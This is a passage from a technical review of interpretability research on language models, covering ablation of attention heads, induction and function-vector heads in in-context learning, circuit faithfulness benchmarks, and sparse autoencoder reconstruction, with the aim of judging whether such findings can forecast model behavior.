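A single ablation shows only how the model behaves on the tested prompts when one head's output is replaced in a particular way. A large drop is good evidence that the head matters on those prompts, provided that ablating random heads does less, but a small drop doesn't show that the head is unimportant. The size of the drop isn't a reliable lower limit on the head's contribution either, because breakage can inflate it. Rushing and Nanda think the search for circuits still mostly works despite this problem, since it only has to separate important heads from unimportant ones, and a few heads matter far more than the rest. A numerical forecast doesn't have that margin for error, because it depends on the size of each head's contribution.

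Joint ablation reveals some effects that single ablations miss. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28 from 2.57. Removing them together with the eight backups lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects. Their scoring method finds backups with only two extra runs per candidate head, but the researcher must already know which heads to remove first. They also prove that measurements on the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. The two can have the same activation, slope and single-ablation effect, and differ only after the main heads are removed. Ahmad and colleagues would argue that real backups are rarely so dormant. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the straight-line rule, and all seven already opposed the signal in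 the intact model.

The number of combinations is another obstacle. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of ablating a set of components equals the sum of the single effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more. Three heads have four such terms, while the 26 heads in Wang's circuit have about 67 million, of which 325 are pairs. Nothing guarantees that the terms beyond pairs are small. When Vaidyanathan's team ablated all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, the logit difference fell by 3.68 on average, less than when they ablated only the 26 heads in the circuit. Each joint ablation measures the effect for only one set of heads on one set of prompts.

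A fitted repair term comes closer to a forecast. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each unit's line on doses of +1, 0 and −1, froze it, and measured the contributions at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model, and the median error was at most 9% of a unit's range. But the new doses lay between those used for fitting. Beyond −1, where a zero ablation can fall, the response flattened and the line no longer fit.

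Ahmad's team also tried to predict the slopes from the weights alone, by measuring how closely each unit's input weights line up with what the core neurons write. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of the slope, but it did not give the slope's sign or exact value.

A repair term fitted to one model can also fail badly on another. The 108% share from Pythia-410M would predict that the 12-billion-parameter model improves slightly after the damage, but it lost 0.58 logits. Even a term that matches a model's average repair may not predict its accuracy, because repair varies by prompt. If a head contributes 1.5 logits to a margin of 1, and the model repairs the loss fully on half the prompts and not at all on the others, the average margin after ablation is still positive at 0.25, but half the answers are wrong.

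## Which attention heads carry a task learned from the prompt

Researchers have proposed two main groups of attention heads as the source of in-context learning. The first candidates were induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Later work found heads whose outputs represent a whole task, such as "give the opposite". Experiments show that small groups of heads matter, but the results differ on which ones. Removing a group also lowers accuracy by an amount that depends on the task, the number of shots and the size of the group.

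### The case for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training. Most of the model's in-context learning, measured as the fall in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, appeared in the same period. When the researchers changed the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time, the timing of in-context learning shifted too.

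Their evidence for large models is mainly correlational, and they noted that in-context learning depends in a complicated way on which heads are ablated and is not a sum of the heads' contributions.

### Building and testing a function vector

A function vector is an activation vector, built from the outputs of certain heads, that makes a model perform a task without examples. Todd and colleagues introduced the term in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024). Hendel, Geva and Globerson published a closely related finding in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023). Yin and Steinhardt describe and apply the following procedure in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), illustrated here with antonyms as the task.

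1. Run the model on many prompts, each with ten antonym pairs and a new word. For every head, average its output over the prompts.
2. Make corrupted prompts by shuffling the answers, so that "hot" might come before "small". The format stays the same, but the examples no longer show the task.
3. On each corrupted prompt, replace one head's output with its average from the intact prompts, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises. The average rise is the head's function-vector score.
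4. Select the heads with the highest scores and add up their average outputs. The sum is the function vector.
5. Add the vector to the residual stream on corrupted prompts, or on prompts without examples, and measure the accuracy.

If the right answer has a probability of 0.04 on a corrupted prompt and 0.10 after the replacement, the head scores 0.06 on that prompt. Because the score is a difference in probability, it also depends on the rest of the model.

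Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 models on 40 tasks, building vectors from the top 2% of heads and adding them a third of the way through the layers. In most models, though not Pythia-2.8B, the vector restored most of the accuracy the model reaches on intact prompts. This shows that the heads' outputs are enough to start a task. Researchers have to remove the heads to find out whether a model relies on them when its examples are intact.

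### Removing induction heads and function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave each head a function-vector score and an induction score, which measures its attention to the token that induction would copy on a repeated sequence of random tokens. They computed function-vector scores on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, with ten examples per prompt.

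In seven of the twelve models, no head was in the top 2% on both the induction score and the function-vector score, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. Ablating the top induction heads can therefore also remove some of the function-vector mechanism.

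To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt used mean ablation with exclusion. When they removed induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% for function vectors, and when they removed function-vector heads, they skipped the top 2% for induction. They removed between 1% and 20% of all heads. Without exclusion, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, but less than removing function-vector heads. With exclusion, in models above one billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head had similar effects. They plot the drops as curves and give no table of values, so their results support a ranking of the two groups better than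 an exact effect size for either.

The choice of measure explains part of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed the difference in loss between early and late tokens more than removing function-vector heads did, although the two effects were closer in larger models. Someone using this loss difference to forecast few-shot accuracy would therefore have started with the wrong heads.

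Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, found that induction heads had large effects in two bigger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked heads by a similar induction score, replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with averages, and compared the effect with that of removing random heads from the same layers. In one task, the model had to label four letters "Foo" if they repeated a pair, as in "Q A Q A", and "Bar" otherwise. In another, it had to sort word pairs by category, such as separating fruit-animal pairs from furniture-profession pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

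| Model and task | Intact | 1% induction heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B, repeated letters, 10 shots | 91.3 | 59.7 | 51.5 | 85.9 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, 10 shots | 99.4 | 96.2 | 69.4 | 99.3 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, repeated letters, 10 shots | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 86.9 | 84.1 |
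| InternLM2-20B, word pairs with four labels, 20 shots | 77.3 | 67.9 | 41.3 | 76.8 | 73.1 |

They also kept the heads but blocked their attention to the tokens that induction would copy. In Llama-3-8B, this usually hurt performance about as much as removing the heads. In InternLM2-20B it hurt more. On the repeated-letter task, blocking this attention in 3% of heads lowered accuracy by 26.9 points, compared with 15.6 for removing them. On ordinary language tasks, they measured how much ten examples improved performance over none. For judging whether a sentence is subjective, removing 1% of induction heads from Llama-3-8B cut this gain by 63.8%, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%.

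Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude heads with high function-vector scores, and Yin and Steinhardt attribute earlier results of this kind to the overlap. They may be right, but they didn't test the same models or letter and word-pair tasks as Crosbie and Shutova. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, such as capitals, antonyms and translation, use pairings that a model learned in training, so the prompt only has to indicate which pairing to use. "Foo" and "Bar" have no meaning outside the prompt, so the model has to retrieve the right label from the examples, and heads that match and copy are well suited to this. Kahardipraja et al. (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, similarly distinguish heads that retrieve information from the prompt from heads that store knowledge about entities. Both ablation results could therefore be correct for their own tasks.

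### Induction over roles instead of tokens

The two kinds of head may also be more alike than their scores suggest. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama3-70B on sequences of random tokens that follow the rule ABA or ABB. After two examples such as "cup road cup" and "lamp fish lamp", the model has to complete "tree salt" with "tree". It was right 95% of the time. Literal induction can't do this, because the tokens in the third sequence do not appear in the examples.

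They swapped head outputs between prompts in which the same token had different roles, and found three groups of heads:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, mark each token with its role in the pattern.
- Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, predict which role comes next from the earlier examples.
- Retrieval heads, in late layers, find the token that has this role in the current sequence and raise its logit.

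Removing the top-scoring heads of any one group quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Removing the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, as a control, had the same effect only once almost all of the model's heads were gone. This is a weaker control than removing random heads, because it picks heads that are unlikely to matter.

Across all heads, the symbolic induction score correlated at only 0.13 with the standard induction score but at 0.82 with the function-vector score. Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same set. If so, function-vector heads perform a kind of induction over roles, which a test with repeated random tokens does not detect. Yin and Steinhardt's results on training are compatible with this. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector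 heads around step 16,000, and many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change from a function-vector head to an induction head.

### Scores and the effect of removal

A head's score would be useful for forecasting if it predicted how much accuracy the model loses without the head. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested a related assumption by trying to strengthen induction heads during training. They trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text. They trained others with the same compute on text mixed with copying exercises, in which a string of 20 random tokens appears twice.

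In the two smaller sizes, the exercises produced slightly more induction heads, and produced them two or three layers earlier in the network, but few-shot accuracy hardly changed. At 0.5 billion parameters, the best model trained with exercises averaged 23.9 on 14 standard benchmarks, against 23.6 for the model trained on ordinary text. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on ordinary text did clearly better on simple function tasks like those used for function vectors, but it also had the earlier and higher induction peaks. The evidence that stronger induction scores are not enough to improve few-shot accuracy therefore comes mainly from the two smaller sizes.

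Sabry and Belz removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer and measured the relative change in score on the function tasks.

| Model size | Trained on ordinary text | Trained with copying exercises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | −4.9% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −10.3% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −14.5% |

At every size, models trained on ordinary text depended more on their induction heads than models trained with the exercises. Sabry and Belz suggest that the exercises create redundant heads that can replace one another. The individual figures are noisy, since removing the same number of random heads raised the score of the smallest ordinary-text model by 17%. But even if only the order is reliable, a head's high induction score doesn't determine how much the model depends on it.

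Function-vector scores also do not reliably predict how much different models depend on their function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt found that the gap between the effects of removing function-vector heads and removing induction heads grows with model size, but the scores show no clear trend with size. Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B have unusually high scores, while the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has very low ones. Someone forecasting from the scores would have expected Llama 2 to depend little on these heads.

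One reason is that the score measures how much a head's average output helps when the examples are corrupted, whereas ablation measures how much performance drops when the head is removed and the examples are intact. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), a study of Llama-3.1-70B, draws this distinction and therefore measures the effects of removal separately.

The same work compared attribution patching, a fast gradient-based estimate of each head's effect, with fully replacing each head's output. The top 20 heads from the two methods overlapped by 95%. Over all heads, the correlation between the effects was 0.98, but the correlation between their ranks was only 0.60. Attribution patching is therefore adequate for picking the strongest heads but ranks the weak ones poorly. If a task is spread over a hundred heads, a forecast must also include the small contributions.

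### The choice of cut-off

Each of these studies uses a cutoff for how many heads to count. Yin and Steinhardt's 2% is one of 48 heads in the smallest Pythia model and about 20 of 1,024 in Llama 2. In Crosbie and Shutova's experiments on Llama-3-8B, 1% is about 10 heads and 3% is about 31. On the word pairs, removing 10 heads lowered the score by only 3 points, while removing 31 lowered it by 30. On the repeated letters, removing the first 10 heads lowered the score by 32 points, and removing the other 21 lowered it by only 8 more. A researcher who stopped at 1% would have concluded that induction heads hardly matter for the word pairs.

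The effect of removing heads also depends on the number of shots, and adding shots can make it larger or smaller. Removing 1% of induction heads from Llama-3-8B lowered accuracy on the word pairs by 11.0 points with 5 shots but by only 3.2 with 10. On recognizing letter sequences like "V D D D", the same ablation lowered accuracy by 4.8 points with 5 shots and 23.6 with 10. Ceiling and floor effects probably explain much of this. With 10 shots the model is almost perfect on the word pairs, so on many prompts it can lose some margin and still answer correctly. With 5 shots it gets only 68% on the letter sequences, where guessing gives 50%, so accuracy can't fall far.

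Different selection methods also produce different lists. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) compares the standard function-vector score with a newer method in Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, and the two top-ten lists share only five or six. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compares heads that have a large causal effect with heads that represent a concept the same way across prompt formats, such as open questions and multiple choice. For lists of up to 20 heads, the overlap is close to zero. Some disagreement is expected because these methods select for different properties. But forecasting behavior on prompts in a new format might require both lists, and nobody has shown how to combine them.

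### Heads that work against the right answer

A list of important heads can also mix heads with opposite effects. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied three Pythia models of 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained four labeled pairs of numbers, such as "3,5,A" and "1,2,B", and the model had to infer the rule and label a fifth pair. One of the two families of rules included "A if the sum exceeds 7". In the other, called modular, the label depended on whether the sum was divisible by a certain number.

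Wang selected heads that respond to the labels, then changed the rule behind the examples to see whether each head pushed toward the right label or away from it. Wang calls the supporting heads writers and the others cancellers, and tested both groups on 500 new prompts per setting. In all six combinations of model and rule family, zeroing the writers lowered the average margin of the right label over the wrong one, and zeroing the cancellers raised it. Zeroing the cancellers also raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points.

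Under zero ablation, the group effects also nearly added up, with the effect of removing both groups within 0.09 nats of the sum of the separate effects. In one setting, removing the writers changed the margin by −0.25, removing the cancellers changed it by +0.29, and removing both left it almost unchanged. A researcher who tested only the joint removal would have concluded that these heads did nothing. The effects were less additive under mean ablation, where the discrepancy in one setting was 0.17 nats, half the size of the joint effect.

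Even the direction of the change in accuracy can depend on the method. The table shows Wang's results for Pythia-1B on the modular rules.

| Heads ablated | Replacement | Change in average margin (nats) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | | 54.6% |
| Writers | Zero | −0.99 | 31.2% |
| Writers | Average output | −0.40 | 63.4% |
| Cancellers | Zero | +0.21 | 58.2% |
| Cancellers | Average output | +0.26 | 56.4% |
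| Both | Zero | −0.78 | 38.6% |
| Both | Average output | −0.25 | 67.4% |

Both ways of ablating the writers lower the average margin, but accuracy falls by 23 points with one and rises by 9 with the other. These models do only slightly better than chance on the task, so part of the change in accuracy may come from a general shift toward one of the two labels. Larger models that have mastered a task might behave more regularly.

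A head's role can also change with the task. Removing the group of cancellers that Wang found in Pythia-410M with the first family of rules lowers the right answer's logit by 1.56 on antonyms but raises it on country capitals. Ranking heads by the size of their effect doesn't solve this. Over the three models, the top-20 lists contained 9 of the 14 cancellers and 1 of the 27 writers for the first family of rules, and 1 of the 13 cancellers and 16 of the 27 writers for the modular rules. A forecast that added up the sizes of the effects without their signs would count heads that oppose the right answer as supporting it.

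### From the strength of a vector to accuracy

Single heads are poor predictors, so researchers might do better with the vector the heads produce together. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, found that this vector is approximately a weighted sum of contributions from the individual examples. They computed a function vector for each prompt, mainly in Gemma-2-2B, by adding the outputs of the function-vector heads at the last position. To get the contribution of a single example, they blocked attention from the last position to all the other examples. They fitted one weight per example position over a batch of prompts. For prompts with 3, 5 or 10 examples, the weighted sum explained at least 87.5% of the variance in the full vector on average, and it reproduced most of the full vector's effect on the model.

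The weights can shift substantially when information can pass from earlier examples to later ones. The heads also attend more to examples that fit only one task. If the task is to capitalize words, they attend less to "Paris -> Paris", which also fits the rule "copy the word", than to unambiguous pairs. A forecast for a new prompt would need to account for how ambiguous its examples are.

Predicting a function vector is also different from predicting accuracy. Wang and colleagues measure a vector's quality by adding it to prompts without examples, at many layers and several strengths, and recording the best accuracy. That accuracy is known only after testing all the settings, and it isn't the accuracy the model reaches when it reads the examples itself. None of the studies in this section uses the strength of a function vector to predict few-shot accuracy before measuring that accuracy.

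The function vector's effect depends heavily on what later layers do with it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports the layer at which adding the vector works best and the layer at which the answer first becomes readable, meaning that applying the unembedding matrix to the residual stream ranks the answer near the top. On tasks where the answer becomes readable at all, it does so 10 to 25 layers after the best layer for adding the vector. For plurals in a Llama model, the best layer was 8 and the answer became readable at layer 24. The function vector therefore doesn't write the answer itself, and its direct effect on the answer's logit is a poor measure of its total effect.

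*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a model that processes images. Accuracy peaked when the researchers added the vector around layer 19, and they interpret the vector as a trigger for nonlinear computation in later layers. The score also depends on how the vectors are added. In the Gemma-2-2B experiments of *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, adding each head's vector at that head's own layer gave an average score of 0.570, while adding their sum at a single layer gave 0.442.

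## How well circuits reproduce task performance

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating the rest of the model and measuring how much of the task performance remains. They call the result the circuit's faithfulness. Faithfulness measures behavior, but only on prompts that researchers have already run, and it changes with the type of ablation, the measure of performance and the choice of prompts.

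### The normalized score

A common version of the score appears in Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the paper that introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark:

```
faithfulness = (m(circuit) - m(empty)) / (m(model) - m(empty))
```

Mueller's team pairs each prompt with a counterfactual, a similar prompt that often has a different right answer. The measure m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the counterfactual's answer. They use resample ablation, which replaces a component's value with its value on the counterfactual, and m(empty) is m when they ablate every component.

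Suppose the full model favors the right name by 3 logits on a John-and-Mary sentence, and the counterfactual swaps the two names. With everything ablated, the model gives the output it would give on the counterfactual, so m(empty) is −3. If the circuit favors the right name by 1.8 logits, its faithfulness is (1.8 + 3) / (3 + 3), or 80%. With this baseline, a circuit that gives both names equal logits scores 50%.

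The score can also exceed 100%. A circuit that omits the attention heads that push against the right answer can favor that answer by 4.2 logits, which gives a score of 7.2 / 6, or 120%. This circuit is as far from the model's behavior as the one that scored 80%.

A high average can hide large errors on single prompts. Suppose the model favors the right answer by 3 logits on each of ten prompts. A circuit that favors it by 3.6 on nine of them and −3 on the tenth averages 2.94, a faithfulness of 98%, although it gets one answer in ten wrong. Real circuits also make errors on single prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied copying circuits in small Pythia models. Leaving aside the smallest model, pairs of circuits agreed on whether a prompt got the right answer in only 78% to 93% of cases. When two circuits disagree on a prompt, at least one of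 them fails to match the model there.

Some researchers calculate the ratio for each prompt and then average the ratios. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) does this and warns that a small gap between m(model) and the baseline can inflate the score. If the gap on one prompt is 0.2 logits and the circuit overshoots m(model) by 0.6, that prompt scores 400%.

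### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The MIB benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. Its circuit track covers indirect object identification (the John-and-Mary sentences), two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colors, and school science questions, in four open models of up to 8 billion parameters. The prompts contain no worked examples. Mueller and colleagues explain that many interpretability studies avoid in-context learning because it is hard to separate from the task itself.

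MIB measures faithfulness at several circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges (the connections between components) to all of them, and summarizes the curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so it equals 1 if the circuit matches the model at every size, and higher counts as better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. MIB recommends CPR for finding components that help with a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on it.

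*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on hidden test prompts. On the John-and-Mary task in Llama-3.1 8B, several methods reached a CMD of 0.01, compared with 0.74 for random circuits. On the harder science questions in the same model, CMD ranged from 0.18 to 0.37. CPR was often far above 1. EAP-IG, a gradient-based method, had a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 on John-and-Mary sentences in Gemma-2 2B. These two scores must come from different selections of edges, because an average faithfulness of 3.20 is at least 2.20 away from 1.

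CMD is the more relevant score for forecasting because it measures distance from the model's behavior. But a CMD near zero is weak evidence that small circuits match the model. The score is an area computed over the share of edges included, so circuits with fewer than 1% of the edges account for only 1% of the range. A method whose circuits recovered none of the model's performance up to that size and all of it beyond would still score below 0.02.

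*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) raises another objection to CMD. It argues that a method that correctly finds components with strong negative effects will include them in the circuit, which lowers the circuit's faithfulness and worsens its CMD. The objection is fair when CMD is used to rank discovery methods. For forecasting, though, a circuit that includes the opposing heads but too few of the supporting ones still gives the wrong margin for the model.

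### How the test conditions change the result

The counterfactual input partly defines the task. Mueller and colleagues note that if this input replaces a name with a random one, the test measures whether the model prefers the right name to a random name, which is different from naming the right person.

Bayat Makou and colleagues show how much the other choices matter. Their task is close to pure induction. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words and the first five again, and should then produce the target. They drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data, plus a mixed control, and ran discovery three times per condition in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. Their discovery method, ACDC, removes an edge if replacing its signal with the one from a corrupted prompt barely changes the output.

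The researchers then added the edges found for only one frequency band to a core of edges found in all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, the additional edges raised accuracy by 76 points when they ablated the rest of the model with values from corrupted prompts. The gain was 14 points with mean ablation and less than one point with zero ablation.

The score also depends on what counts as keeping a component. A researcher can keep only the edges in the circuit, or every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. In Pythia-1.4B, the core alone had an accuracy of about 12% under the first rule and 85 percentage points higher under the second. Bayat Makou and colleagues say most studies use the second, more permissive rule.

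A circuit's faithfulness also depends on the method used to find it. EAP-IG extends attribution patching by averaging the slope over several points between the corrupted prompt and the original. In Pythia-1.4B, ACDC found circuits with 88% accuracy, while EAP-IG's circuits had 2% accuracy with the same number of edges and 60% with five times as many. Yet EAP-IG is among the strongest methods on MIB, so a method's good benchmark score doesn't guarantee that it will find a faithful circuit for another task.

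### Necessity, consistency and specificity

The 75 circuits pass the usual tests of sufficiency and necessity. In every model but the smallest, each circuit recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy on the words it came from. Ablating the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to less than 0.5% in the other six. But these tests did not identify a unique circuit. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same band had an average overlap of only 0.39, and the overlap between bands was 0.37.

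Li and Subramani therefore added two tests, consistency across examples and specificity to the task. Their tasks were addition, Boolean logic, John-and-Mary sentences, multiple-choice questions about colors, and easy and hard science questions. Their models were two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, and Qwen3-4B. For each example they took the top 10% of units by attribution score, and they defined the task's circuit as the units that appeared for at least half of the examples. They then set the circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Their formula for necessity is:

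```
necessity = (accuracy without a random set - accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy
```

Suppose accuracy is normally 90%, falls to 25% when the circuit is ablated, and falls to 70% when a random set of the same size is ablated. Necessity is then 0.5. The table compares circuits of single neurons with circuits of heads and MLP layers, and some results for the latter appeared earlier. Each cell gives the result for EAP-IG, then for RelP, a related method with a modified gradient calculation. Reuse is the median share of an example's circuit that is also in the task's circuit. The specificity gap is the extra accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's.

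| Measure | Heads and MLP layers | Single neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reuse across examples | 88.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
| Necessity | 0.56 / 0.11 | 0.49 / 0.50 |
| Specificity gap (points of accuracy) | 0.7 / 5.4 | 29.4 / 26.8 |

Neuron circuits show the opposite of the earlier result, in that they are specific but not consistent. Both patterns held when Li and Subramani used mean ablation instead of zero ablation.

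The composition of the larger-grained circuits explains much of this. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP layers, and a circuit with 10% of the model's components has 24 components. With EAP-IG, 20 to 24 of these were MLP layers on every task. Such circuits will recur across examples and overlap between tasks. Li and Subramani compared ablating the components that two tasks shared with ablating those that only one task used. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components found only for addition removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

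Li and Subramani also built circuits from learned features in Gemma 2 2B, which were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. On John-and-Mary sentences, ablating all 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while those that select the name vary between examples. If so, a list of features from old prompts would omit the ones that produce the answer on a new prompt.

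Kisako and colleagues found more separation between tasks. They extracted circuits of edges for ten tasks in five models of up to 8 billion parameters. Circuits for arithmetic written in digits and in number words were similar, but arithmetic circuits did poorly on grammar tasks and vice versa. The disagreement probably comes from the unit of analysis. Ablating a whole MLP layer affects every task that uses it, even if the tasks use different connections to it.

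### The case for shared components

Li and Subramani suggest that the overlap may reflect how the model works rather than a failure of the method. Training may lead models to develop general operations that many tasks use, and in-context learning plausibly works because a model can apply the same retrieval and binding operations to new material. They cite earlier work in which the John-and-Mary circuit of GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about colored objects.

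Circuits for unrelated tasks, such as addition and science questions, also share components, so overlap alone doesn't show that two tasks share an algorithm. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits. Of these, 14 were MLP layers and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start of the text.

Reuse of components could help forecasting, because a researcher could measure a shared component once and apply the result to many tasks. But the list of components would then explain little about the differences between tasks. Gemma 2 2B gets 100% on John-and-Mary sentences and 57% on the hard science questions, though its EAP-IG circuits for the two tasks consist mostly of the same MLP layers. The 43-point difference must come largely from what those layers compute on each prompt.

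### Moving to a new kind of prompt

A forecast usually concerns prompts that differ from those used to find the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only the frequency of the words. Between 81% and 97% of the gain from the edges found for one frequency band carried over to the other bands. The researchers found no reliable evidence that the model processes rare and common words differently. To check that their tests could detect such a difference, they trained small models to follow two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the two mechanisms.

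A circuit's accuracy did not always carry over to words of a different frequency. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words got 92% right on common ones, while circuits found on common words got 72% right on rarer ones. The full model scored at least 93% on every frequency band, so a forecast of its accuracy on rarer words based on the common-word circuits would have been about 20 points too low. In a second task, subject-verb agreement, the difference was reversed in four of the five models.

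Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether circuits still work when the form of the prompt changes. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example using sentences with two people or with three, and found a separate circuit for each variant in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In 43 of the 136 pairs of variants they tested, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. Only one of the two circuits did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. They counted any shortfall larger than the sampling noise as a failure, so some of the failures may be small.

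In one task, the model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to name the contents of a box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first item scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. This matters for learning curves because adding shots also changes how many examples the model has to search and where the relevant one is. For completing a repeated sequence, the task closest to induction, circuits transferred in both directions between all nine pairs of variants.

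A good score on a mixed set of prompts can also hide separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues found one circuit on an equal mixture of arithmetic and box questions in Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, an average of 0.81, while a circuit found on arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on boxes. If nine tenths of the new prompts were box questions, the first circuit's average would fall to about 0.72 in the same model (assuming equal logit gaps on the two tasks).

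Rai and colleagues propose grouping the examples by their attribution scores and finding a circuit for each group. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the grouping mostly separated the two variants. In the other pairs, it was not consistently better than random grouping. They leave open how to assign a new example to a group, which a forecast would require.

Faithfulness is a ratio, so a score of 100% on new prompts means that the circuit and the model have the same average logit difference there, but it doesn't give the size of that difference. Researchers have to measure the size by running the model or the circuit on those prompts, and running the circuit also requires the ablated components' outputs on the counterfactuals. Even a circuit that transfers perfectly therefore doesn't provide a forecast.

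## What sparse feature dictionaries fail to reconstruct

The circuits discussed so far consist mostly of heads, MLP layers and neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits an activation into learned features, each meant to represent one concept, but the features don't add up to the whole activation. A forecast that uses only the features leaves out whatever the missing part contributes to the behavior, and the size of the missing part doesn't reliably predict that contribution.

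### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE is a small network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation x, such as the residual stream after one layer, into a long list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activation, adds up the results and a constant vector, and outputs a reconstruction, x̂. Training minimizes the following loss:

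```
loss = ||x - x̂||² + sparsity penalty
```

A standard sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to minimize the squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction, plus a penalty that grows with either the sum of the feature activations or the number of active features. A TopK SAE needs no penalty, because it keeps only the k largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. Delisle and Tan (2026) trained TopK SAEs in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. For GPT-2, whose activations have 768 entries, they used 3,072 features, with at most 64 active at once, and trained on five million activations.

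Without a limit on active features, a dictionary of this size could reproduce the activations almost perfectly, but nothing would make its features match concepts. A tighter limit encourages simpler descriptions but makes the reconstruction worse.

### Missing variance and added loss

The usual measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

```
FVU = average of ||x - x̂||² / average of ||x - mean of x||²
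```

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0 for a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs its input perfectly and 1 for one that always outputs the mean. In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 experiments, the median FVU was 0.83% with 32 active features, 0.68% with 64 and 0.51% with 128.

Researchers also splice the reconstruction into the model. They replace x with x̂, let the later layers compute from it, and record how much the loss on the next token rises. Many studies convert this increase into a percentage called loss recovered. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, define it as:

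```
loss recovered = 1 - (loss with SAE - normal loss) / (loss with zeros - normal loss)
```

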